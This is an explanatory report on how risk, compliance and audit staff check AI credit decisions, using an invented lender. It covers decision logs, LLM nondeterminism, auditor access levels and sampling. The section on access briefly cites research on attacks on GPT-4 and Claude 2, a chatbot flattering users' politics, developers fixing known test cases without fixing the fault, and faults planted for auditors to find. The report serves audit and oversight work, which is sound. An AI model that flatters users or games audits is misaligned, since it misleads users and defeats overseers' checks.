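# How second-line functions and auditors check AI-driven decisions

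## Who independently checks AI-driven decisions

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, a payout, an interview or a benefit. The business unit that runs such a system answers for its results and usually wants it to succeed, so most large organisations have others check it. Risk and compliance staff set standards and question the unit's choices. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. External auditors give an opinion that others rely on.

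This arrangement predates the current wave of AI. When US bank regulators issued their best-known guidance on checking models in 2011, they had in mind tools for valuing assets and running stress tests. Auditors took many of their terms from financial auditing. Finance still has the most developed rules, so a lender is a convenient example.

### An invented lender and its decisions

The lender is invented, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. It makes 120,000 credit decisions a year, 10,000 each month. An AI system decides 100,000 applications alone. Underwriters, the staff who judge credit applications, decide the other 20,000 after seeing the system's recommendation. A system version is one fixed combination of model, settings, prompts, data sources, rules and tools. The lender updated the system once, on 1 December, so the old version handled 110,000 applications that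 year and the new one handled 10,000.

All 120,000 decisions are AI-influenced, meaning that an AI system made them or a person made them after seeing its output. The person's role can vary. If a refusal goes straight from the system to the applicant, the system has made the decision, even if an employee watches the refusal rate on a dashboard. If an employee must release the refusal first, the employee approves the system's output, which stands unless someone objects. An underwriter who reads the file, weighs the recommendation with everything else and reaches a conclusion is making the decision with AI advice. On paper, the lender's 20,000 are advised decisions, but an underwriter who has no time to read the file and always agrees is only approving the system's output.

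The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, made a similar distinction in a framework for its examiners. It announced the framework on 4 November 2026 in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the federal government's new name for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the two key terms in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Human-in-the-loop" means that someone reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest. Under that scheme, the lender's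 automated applications would get the closest scrutiny and the underwriters' files slightly less. The lighter scrutiny may not be justified, because merely naming a human reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight, as the law firm Steptoe warns in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

### From proposal to audit

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sorts the checking roles into three "lines". Its Three Lines Model (IIA, 2020) revised an older scheme, the "three lines of defense". In 2024, the IIA aligned the model's wording with the glossary of its Global Internal Audit Standards, the profession's rulebook, which took effect in January 2025.

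At the lender, work begins in the first line, the business unit that will run the system and own its results. The head of consumer credit, who answers to the chief executive, proposes the system and writes down its purpose. A purpose such as "improve underwriting" is too vague for later checkers to test. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests testable boundaries and a clear split between what a system may do alone and what calls for review, approval or escalation. The IIA leaves responsibility for managing the risk with the first line, however many others check the system afterwards.

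The proposal then goes to the second line, which consists of the risk, compliance and model-validation staff who set standards and challenge the first line. A validator checks whether the design suits the lender's borrowers and compares the system's predictions with what earlier borrowers did. A compliance officer checks whether the lender could explain a refusal to an applicant as the law requires. They can accept the system, attach conditions or send it back. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need leaves no time for it, the current US text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, suggests limiting use or monitoring the system more closely in the meantime. The second line keeps monitoring the system after launch, and the credit department should bring the December update back to it before installing it.

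The validator reports to the chief risk officer, and the compliance officer reports to the chief compliance officer. Both chiefs may have a direct line to the board, which some regulators require, but they are still part of management. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". For example, the chief risk officer who approves the system may also have helped set the year's lending target.

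Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the executive without management present. Under the Federal Reserve text, auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the related policies. They do not rebuild or revalidate the model. At the lender, they would ask for the validation report on the December version, trace what happened to each objection in it, and examine actual decisions to see whether the reports match what happened.

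Independence also limits what internal audit may take on. Under IIA guidance, internal auditors decline to give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. Under the Global Internal Audit Standards, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired for 12 months after that responsibility ends. If the lender's chief audit executive also ran compliance for a while, the board would need a qualified third party to audit it.

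An external auditor may be that third party. The lender might hire one because a law or regulator requires it, or because the board wants an outside view. The auditor reports to whoever the engagement names, often the board and sometimes a regulator or the public. External opinions differ widely in what they cover. Government examiners also come from outside, but they work for the state and the lender cannot choose them. In October 2026 the three federal bank regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to two unnamed people cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

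Real organisations are less orderly than this sequence. The IIA stresses that its lines describe roles, that all of them operate at once, and that one team or even one person may hold both first- and second-line roles. At a small lender, the same analyst could both tune the system and review it, and this would still fit the IIA's model. An organisation chart showing three lines is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the system independently.

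### Effective challenge, and the rules behind it

The IIA also holds that internal audit provides the most objective assurance. That may well be true, but an auditor who is independent because they answer to the board is still not much use without the skill to follow a validation report.

Bank regulators call the fuller requirement "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. If the lender's validator suspects that the system underrates people with irregular incomes, she needs a salary that does not depend on the launch date, the skill to prove it, and enough standing to make the credit department fix any fault or cancel the launch. The Federal Reserve accordingly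 treated critical review by knowledgeable people, and the actions that followed from it, as signs of good validation.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve sent out the new version, SR 26-2, under a cover letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance retains effective challenge, and challengers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to effect change. Validation still consists of a review of the model's concept, a comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring in use.

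The revised US guidance omits much of the surrounding detail. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, the cuts include the detailed treatment of separate reporting lines and pay practices, the list of internal audit tasks, and the analysis of overrides, which are cases where staff depart from a model's output. The table compares both US texts with their British counterpart, supervisory statement SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published in 2023 and which took effect in May 2024.

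| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method with a quantitative output | A complex quantitative method; simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside | A quantitative method whose output may be quantitative or qualitative |
| Main audience | Every bank under Federal Reserve supervision, in proportion to size and model use | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital |
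| Who validates | Generally staff with no part in development or use and no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure | An independent validation function |
| Repeat review | At least once a year | No fixed interval | Periodic, at a pace that depends on the model's risk tier |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope | No exclusion |

The change on independence has some merit. A separate validation department can approve models without proper scrutiny, and a well-chosen outsider can do a better job for a small bank than a department that exists mainly on paper. But rigour is harder to check than a reporting line, because the checker has to read and understand the validation work. Internal auditors therefore have a harder job under SR 26-2, even though it lists fewer tasks for them.

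Examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under SR 26-2, failure to follow the guidance does not by itself bring supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

For AI, the most important part of SR 26-2 is its exclusion of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts through a series of steps on its own. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose the hypothetical lender is a large US bank. SR 26-2 applies if the bank uses a conventional statistical score, but if a language model reads the application and drafts the recommendation, the bank must instead work out suitable controls from its general risk management. SR 26-2 doesn't cover a plain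 rules engine either, though a refused applicant would notice no difference between the three systems.

Limited separate guidance has followed. When the agencies announced the exclusion, they also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). State regulators then moved ahead of the federal ones. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that their umbrella group published in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

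The OCC followed in November with what Mayer Brown calls the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. OCC (2026) arranges 16 components under six headings, including "Assurance", which covers testing, documentation, vendors, and internal audit with independent challenge. The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, so a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. This is hard to reconcile with SR 26-2, which does not count simple fixed rules as models. The framework gives examiners a guide to what to ask about generative AI but sets no new standard for banks. Mayer Brown points to its permissive wording about what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

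In Britain, the PRA's SS1/23 neither sets separate rules for AI nor exempts it. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a system that writes credit recommendations can count as a model. The PRA also asks firms to consider similar treatment for complex rule-based methods that strongly influence business decisions. Firms must make a named senior manager accountable for the whole model risk framework. An auditor at a British bank can therefore go to that manager and cite an explicit expectation of independent validation, even for a system that an American bank could leave out of its model inventory.

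### What an auditor's words mean

An audit compares what happened with a criterion, which is a statement of what should have happened. A useful criterion leaves little room for argument. Auditors are far more likely to agree on whether a lender met the criterion "Every refusal letter gives the main reason for the refusal" than on whether it met "Decisions should be fair". Evidence is the information that supports a finding, and the Global Internal Audit Standards require it to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. At the lender, the stored application, the system's output and the letter are good evidence of whether the letter gives the main reason. A manager's word that the letters are accurate is weak evidence.

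Auditors test a control, such as a rule or an approval step, in two ways. They check its design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if everyone followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked throughout the audit period. For example, the lender might have a rule that sends every application with conflicting income figures to an underwriter. The rule works from January to November, but the December update renames a data field, the rule stops firing, and conflicting applications go through automatically for a month. An auditor who read the policy and tried one case in June would have seen that the design was sound but missed the operating failure.

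Even if a control works all year, the lender may have decided some applications incorrectly. Governance assurance is a conclusion that policies, roles, approvals and controls exist and that staff follow them. Behavioural evidence consists of observations of what the system and its human reviewers did on actual or test cases. An auditor can have a great deal of governance assurance with very little behavioural evidence.

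The last pair of terms, reasonable and limited assurance, describes how much confidence a conclusion carries. The IIA defines assurance as "independent confirmation and confidence", without grades, but external auditors grade it under an international standard, ISAE 3000. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example that, in the auditor's opinion, the lender's routing rule operated effectively throughout the year. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves more risk. The auditor states this conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the rule failed. An auditor could give limited assurance after interviewing the staff and reading the reports, without opening any of the December files.

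## Records and access needed to reconstruct a decision

An auditor who opens the December files might start with a single refusal. A woman applied to the lender for $15,000 on 9 December. The AI system recommended refusal, an underwriter agreed, and two days later the lender sent her a letter that gave unstable income as the reason. Before judging whether the lender should have refused her, the auditor has to find out what happened. To do that, the auditor needs the decision record, which stores the inputs, system version, output, human action and result for that decision.

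The lender's system has two parts. A language model reads the applicant's details and documents, along with passages that a search tool retrieves from the lender's credit policy. The model then writes a short assessment with a score from 0 to 100. A fixed rule recommends refusal for any score below 60. The woman scored 57, so the rule recommended refusal.

### One refusal, step by step

The auditor begins with the data as they stood on 9 December. Credit bureaus keep updating their files, so a report the auditor orders in March may show debts the applicant did not have in December, or lack an error the bureau has since corrected. The lender therefore needs an exact copy of what the system received. The applicant's form lists two jobs, but the stored input contains only one. Without that copy, the auditor could not tell whether a poor decision came from the system or from the data it received.

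The auditor also needs to know which version of the system made the decision. The December version handled her application. In the November files the auditor checks, both jobs appear wherever an applicant had two, so the update apparently dropped a field. A release number for the model would not be enough, because the lender can change a prompt or a data source without changing the model. Unless the record identifies the whole version, the auditor cannot work out who else the fault affected.

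The auditor then reads the prompt, which is the full text that the model received, and the policy passages that came with it. The search tool might have picked a passage from a withdrawn edition of the policy, which the auditor could not detect from the current manual alone. For their tests in *LLM Output Drift*, IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) logged the edition of the document collection and the origin of each passage, so that someone could replay a run months later even if the documents had changed. They also kept the passages in a fixed order, because a different order could change the model's answer.

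The raw output is the model's text before other software shortens or reformats it. The underwriter's screen showed a score of 57 and the words "unstable income". According to the full text, the bank statements show payments from an employer not listed on the application, and the model treated them as irregular. If the lender had kept only the short version, the auditor would probably have concluded that the woman's income was unstable.

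The record of a decision has to include the rule that turned the score into a recommendation, with the cut-off in force that day. If the credit department raised the cut-off from 55 to 60 on 5 December, a score between those values would have led to approval before that date but not afterwards. An auditor could not find the reason for the difference by studying the model alone.

The auditor also wants to know what the underwriter's screen displayed, whether the underwriter opened the bank statements, and what the underwriter entered and when. Ordinary logs often omit this information, and without it nobody can tell a considered decision from a reflexive click. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, named after the record-keeping article of the European Union's AI law, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient where people work with a high-risk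 system. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, includes users' changes in its practical list of things to log. Timings need some caution, because an underwriter who kept a file open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or may have been away from the desk.

The last item is the result, which includes the letter, any complaint, and any later reversal. With the letter, the auditor can compare the lender's stated reason with the reason in the raw output. Here the two match, but both are wrong because the system never received information about the second job. An auditor with only the letter and the score would have taken this for an ordinary refusal.

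### Testing whether the log is complete

A good record of one decision does not show that the lender recorded all of them. The auditor cannot select unlogged decisions for review, and these may well be the worst ones, because a crash, a timeout or an emergency workaround can cause both a bad decision and a missing record.

The auditor compares the log with a record that the logging software did not produce. For refusals, the letters sent to applicants are a good choice. Suppose the lender's mailing contractor posted 3,000 refusal letters for December decisions, and the log contains 2,940 refusals. The totals differ by 60, but when the auditor matches the two lists by application number, 75 letters have no decision record and 15 recorded refusals have no letter. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss some of these mismatches, and the totals could be equal even if dozens of individual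 cases did not match.

Tracing each letter to the log finds decisions that the lender failed to record. The auditor would read all 75 of these cases and look for a pattern, such as a single night when the logging server was down. Checking that each refusal in the log has a letter finds applicants whom the lender refused without telling them, or test entries that someone left among the real ones.

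Loan accounts serve the same purpose for approvals, but some people never take up the loan, so an approval without an account is not necessarily an error. An account without a recorded approval is more worrying. The auditor should also count applications as they arrive, since one that got stuck in the system would produce neither a letter nor an account.

All of this depends on the second source being independent. If the contractor prints letters from a list that the decision log generates, a decision missing from the log will also have no letter, and the two sources will still match. The auditor has to trace where each list comes from before relying on the match. Who can edit the log also matters. Khatchadourian and Franco used logs that nobody could alter afterwards, and an auditor lacks that protection if the lender lets its credit department correct old records.

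### Why a second run may give a different answer

Running the application through the system again can replace some of this record-keeping if the system uses a conventional scoring formula and the lender has kept the formula and the inputs. A language model, however, may give a different answer when it is run again on the same application.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, partly because its output is deliberately randomized. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. At higher settings, the lender can store the seed, the number that starts the random draws, and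 use it to repeat the same draws later.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect that order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this effect, rather than the usual explanation of random timing inside the chip, as the main reason identical requests get different answers. An application sent at a busy hour can therefore produce slightly different probabilities from the same application sent at night. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that storing the seed does not prevent this variation.

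Answers to the same request can vary widely. Khatchadourian and Franco report that the lab ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero on a model with 235 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) and got 80 different answers. They tested five smaller models on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, summarising information for clients, and writing database queries. They ran each condition 16 times. At temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time, but a model with 120 billion had only 12.5% consistency, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%.

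Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, and they label the largest one "non-compliant". But comparing five models from different makers cannot show that size is the cause of the differences between them, and the label is their own, not a regulator's. Their main measure also required every character to match, so it counted two refusals with slightly different wording as inconsistent. A lender mainly needs to know how often the decision itself changes.

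*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, across several models and types of chip, run-to-run variation mattered most for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Borderline applicants are therefore probably the ones whose outcomes change between runs. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need extra care. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Changing the number or type of chips can have the same effect.

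The model may also have changed since the original decision. Vendors sell access to named, fixed versions, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that outsiders rarely check whether those versions stay the same. Faults in the surrounding software can also affect the output. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic, which traced random anomalies in its Claude models to a sampling program that malfunctioned only at certain batch sizes. A customer's record of the model version would not have revealed that fault.

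Exact replay is possible but adds overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that keeps the order of addition the same at any batch size and accepts a seed with each request. It ran about 34% slower on average, while LMSYS attributes a 61.5% slowdown to the Thinking Machines version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another design whose overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs exact repeatability, so a lender could use it for credit decisions but not for its customer-service chatbot. Only whoever controls the servers can use these options.

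To attempt a replay, the auditor needs the full prompt, the retrieved passages in their original order, the temperature and other sampling settings, the seed, the versions of the model and its software, and the type and number of chips. The model must also still be available, and a vendor may have retired it. Even if a replay is possible, the lender has to store the original output, because only that shows what the underwriter saw on 9 December. Reruns can still show how the system tends to behave. If 20 reruns of the woman's application put 12 scores below 60 and eight at 60 or above, her refusal depended largely on chance, which would be an audit finding.

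### How much access an auditor needs

So far the auditor has needed only stored records and the ability to run the system, but some questions require more. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and the table applies them to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows at the lender |
|---|---|---|
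| Outputs only ("black-box") | Answers to applications that the auditor submits | Trying test applications and comparing the decisions |
| Outputs with scores (one form of "grey-box") | Token probabilities as well as answers | Seeing how close a decision was; spotting small changes in the model |
| Model internals ("white-box") | The model's parameters and intermediate calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Searching directly for inputs that cause failures; looking for hidden faults |
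| Development documents and data ("outside-the-box") | Code, training data, methods and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source; aiming tests at known weak points |

The last row is a kind of access separate from the levels above it, so an auditor could have every document but no access to the model, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot support a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which cases the auditor thinks to try. A developer who learns the cases in advance can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And if the system includes a filter that blocks bad answers, an auditor who sees only outputs cannot test the model and the filter separately.

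An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, on openly available models and then tried them on the closed ones. They also describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If the model's internal calculations contain no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against flattery than a set of neutral-looking answers. A lender's auditor could check for traces of an applicant's ethnicity in the same way, although Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

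*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that output access is the minimum an informative audit needs. This access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper goes too far in claiming that the answers auditors get are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Server load alone can change an answer, and a vendor might give auditors a different version from the one its customers use.

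The two positions are compatible, because one concerns the minimum and the other concerns what a more demanding audit requires. To explain why the woman was refused, the auditor needed good records but not access to the model's internals. Internals matter more when the auditor wants to rule out rare or hidden problems, and researchers have since tested this use by planting faults in models for auditors to find. Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite concerns deliberate attacks on image and chat models, so it applies less directly to lending. They also recommend that an audit report state what access the auditor had, which is easier to accept because readers cannot interpret the result without knowing this.

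Vendors have reasons to refuse deeper access. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can run it without the vendor's safeguards, and the training methods are often trade secrets. Training data and logs may contain personal information about people with no connection to the lender. Some companies also deny that auditors need deeper access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

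They propose ways to limit the risks. A vendor could let auditors run their tests on its own servers without copying the model. Auditors might first develop the tests on a mock version, then have the vendor run them on the real one. For fuller access, auditors could work in a secure room on the vendor's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, already used in financial auditing, would cover what auditors do with what they learn. These measures are not a complete solution, because some calculations that seem harmless to share would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. They also describe the design of a secure but flexible remote service as an open problem.

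Regulators can also compel access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the European Union's AI Office order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. The Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. A bank's own auditor has no such power and must rely on the contract.

### When a vendor runs the model

Many lenders buy their AI systems. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems, and 53% of high-materiality ones, in a survey of 196 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, only 24% did so for third-party systems. The law firm says audit rights and model updates are among the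 points now getting more attention in contracts.

A general right to audit may be of little use. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, visiting its offices in March will not help anyone reconstruct a refusal from 9 December. The lender should ask for the decision records, in a usable format and for a stated period, and for notice before the vendor changes the model or its settings. The audit clause should name everyone who may use these rights, including the lender's internal auditors, its external auditor and its regulator. It should also cover the vendor's suppliers, because a company that sells credit software may rent its language model from someone else.

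Vendors often offer an independent auditor's report instead of an inspection by the lender. This is reasonable for things that are the same for every customer, such as data-centre security or the procedure for approving changes, if the report covers the right service and the right months. The lender still needs evidence about its own prompts, cut-offs, borrowers and underwriters. For example, a vendor could have an excellent report for December even though the lender's data feed was dropping applicants' second jobs.

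Without the vendor's help, the lender can log everything it sends and receives. It can also submit a fixed set of test applications every week and compare the results. If the service returns token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test for customers with no special access, and treats it as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and cost. If a test detects a change in the model, the lender would still have to examine its credit decisions to find out whether they are now better or worse.

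### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

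The article prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no equivalent list for loans, so the argument that a credit log must also show how the underwriter used the system is an interpretation of the law, even if such a log would be useful to an auditor.

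Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same requirement for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months is short for an annual audit, because a lender that kept only the minimum would no longer have its January logs when an auditor arrived in December.

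None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore launch its system in November 2027 and avoid the logging rules for years, but it would still need reliable records of every system version to prove that it had not changed the design significantly.

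## How many decisions to sample, and which ones

Even with complete records, the lender's auditor cannot read all 120,000 decisions. At half an hour a file, that would take 60,000 hours, a year's work for more than 30 people. The auditor instead reads a sample and draws conclusions about the rest. How much the auditor can conclude depends on how many files they read and how they chose them.

Financial auditors have followed written standards on sampling for decades. National regulators publish nearly identical versions of the international standard, ISA 530. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), and Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, publishes *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022). The US equivalent for audits of listed companies is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). These standards deal with invoices and payments, but most of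 their reasoning also applies to credit decisions.

### Deciding what to test

The auditor starts with a claim that a sample could prove wrong, such as "No more than 1% of last year's credit decisions broke the lender's written policy". This specifies which decisions are being tested, what counts as a fault and the highest acceptable fault rate.

The population is the full set of decisions the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Here it is all 120,000 decisions, including any the lender failed to log, so before drawing the sample the auditor adds to the list the 75 December refusals that have letters but no decision records. The list should also cover the whole period, because a sample drawn in October to save time cannot include any decisions made by the December version.

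The sampling unit is what the auditor counts, here one final decision on one application. If the unit were the applicant, a person who applied three times would count only once. The auditor counts a decision with three faults as one error, because the claim is about decisions.

A decision error is a decision that fails a criterion written down before the review began. The FRC requires auditors to count as errors all the conditions relevant to the test and no others. In its example, a payment credited to the wrong customer's account doesn't change the total that customers owe, so it is not an error in a test of that total, although it may matter elsewhere in the audit. Similarly, a misspelled name in a refusal letter is not an error in a test of whether refusals followed policy.

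A decision can be correct even when a control failed. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no evidence of approval may still be a proper payment. Similarly, an underwriter who refuses an application without opening the bank statements has skipped a control, but the refusal may be correct. The auditor needs to choose whether the claim is about the rate of skipped controls or the rate of wrong decisions, because the first will usually be higher.

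Some files will be impossible to judge. If the applicant withdrew before the lender decided, the auditor draws another file, as a financial auditor would for a cancelled cheque. If the records are missing and there is no suitable alternative evidence, the FRC requires the auditor to treat the item as a failure, so a lender can't improve its results by losing its worst files.

The tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which the auditor would still accept the process. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. Those figures are for skipped accounting controls, many of which do no harm. They look far too generous for the credit decisions themselves, since a 5% error rate at the lender means 6,000 wrong decisions a year. The auditor should base the limit on the harm an error causes and set it before opening any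 files, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

### How many error-free files are enough

Suppose a fraction p of all decisions are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The auditor wants this chance to be small when p is at the tolerable rate, because a sample without errors would then lead to a wrong pass. If β is the risk of a wrong pass that the auditor will accept, the sample has to satisfy

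(1 − p)ⁿ = β, which gives n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The auditor rounds n up to the next whole number. For 95% confidence, β is 0.05.

| Tolerable error rate | Wrong decisions a year at that rate | Files needed for 90% confidence | Files needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 120 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For 95% confidence, the number of files to sample is about 3 divided by the tolerable error rate, so a tolerable rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many files.

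The PCAOB gives an example that fits the formula. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items contains no failures, the auditor may accept the control. If it contains two or more, the auditor may reject it. The example does not cover a single failure, but a process with a 5% failure rate would produce one failure or none in 60 items about 19% of the time. That is higher than the 5% to 10% risk the PCAOB says auditors might consider, so one failure should also prevent a pass.

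Here, 95% confidence means that if 5% of decisions were wrong, fewer than one in 20 samples of 59 would contain no errors. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), auditors interpret this confidence level as a 95% probability that the figure they are testing is not materially wrong. The formula doesn't support that stronger claim, because that probability also depends on how likely errors were before the auditor looked.

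Many auditors use fixed sample sizes instead of a formula. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory*, from a company that sells audit software, lists typical sizes of two tests for a monthly control, eight for a weekly one, and 30 for one that operates daily or more often. The auditor can rearrange the formula as p = 1 − β^(1/n) to find which error rates such samples can rule out. At 95% confidence, 30 files without an error rule out only error rates above 9.5%. With 25 files the limit is about 11%, which at the lender would be more than 13,000 wrong decisions a year.

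A large sample can also include too few decisions from one version of the system. If the auditor draws 300 automated decisions at random from the whole year, only about 25 will come from December, when the new version was in use. Even if all 25 are right, the new version could still have an error rate of 11%. In its standard on responding to audit risks, the FRC says auditors should consider controls separately if substantially different ones operated at different times. By the same reasoning, the December version needs its own sample.

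Financial auditors can defend a small sample when other work already provides some of the confidence they need. But when the FRC reviewed seven large audit firms, it found that audit teams who relied on other work usually didn't explain why. Some gave that work too much weight and tested too few items to reach a conclusion. An auditor who reads only 25 credit files because the second line has validated the model should be ready to say what the validation showed about actual decisions.

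Population size has little effect on the number of files an auditor needs to sample, unless the population is small. At a 1% tolerable rate, the auditor needs 299 files for a very large population and 294 for one month's 10,000 decisions. A lender with ten times as many decisions would still need no more than 299. For a branch with 500 decisions, the auditor would have to read 225, which is almost half of them, so sampling saves little work.

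All these sample sizes are for a test that allows no errors, which even a good process can often fail. If the true error rate is 1% and the tolerable rate is 5%, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error 45% of the time. An auditor who expects a few errors can instead read 93 files and allow one error, or read 124 and allow two. With 124 files, the same process would fail only about 13% of the time.

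The auditor has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose an auditor reads 59 files, finds one error, and then reads 34 more to switch to the 93-file plan. This gives the process two chances to pass, so a process with a true error rate of 5% passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why one test can be enough for a rule but not for a model

Auditors often accept a test of one item for a fixed automated control, such as the lender's cut-off of 60. The auditor enters a score of 57 and gets a refusal, then perhaps enters 60 to check the other outcome. Another 58 tests would only repeat the same comparison.

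The FRC explains this by saying that computer processing is inherently consistent, so an automated control should keep working the same way unless someone changes the program or the data it uses. The auditor can therefore spend the time checking who can change the rule, who approves changes, and whether anyone changed it during the year. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal controls, extends this reasoning across years. The auditor may rely on last year's test if the program has not changed and the controls over changes and access still work.

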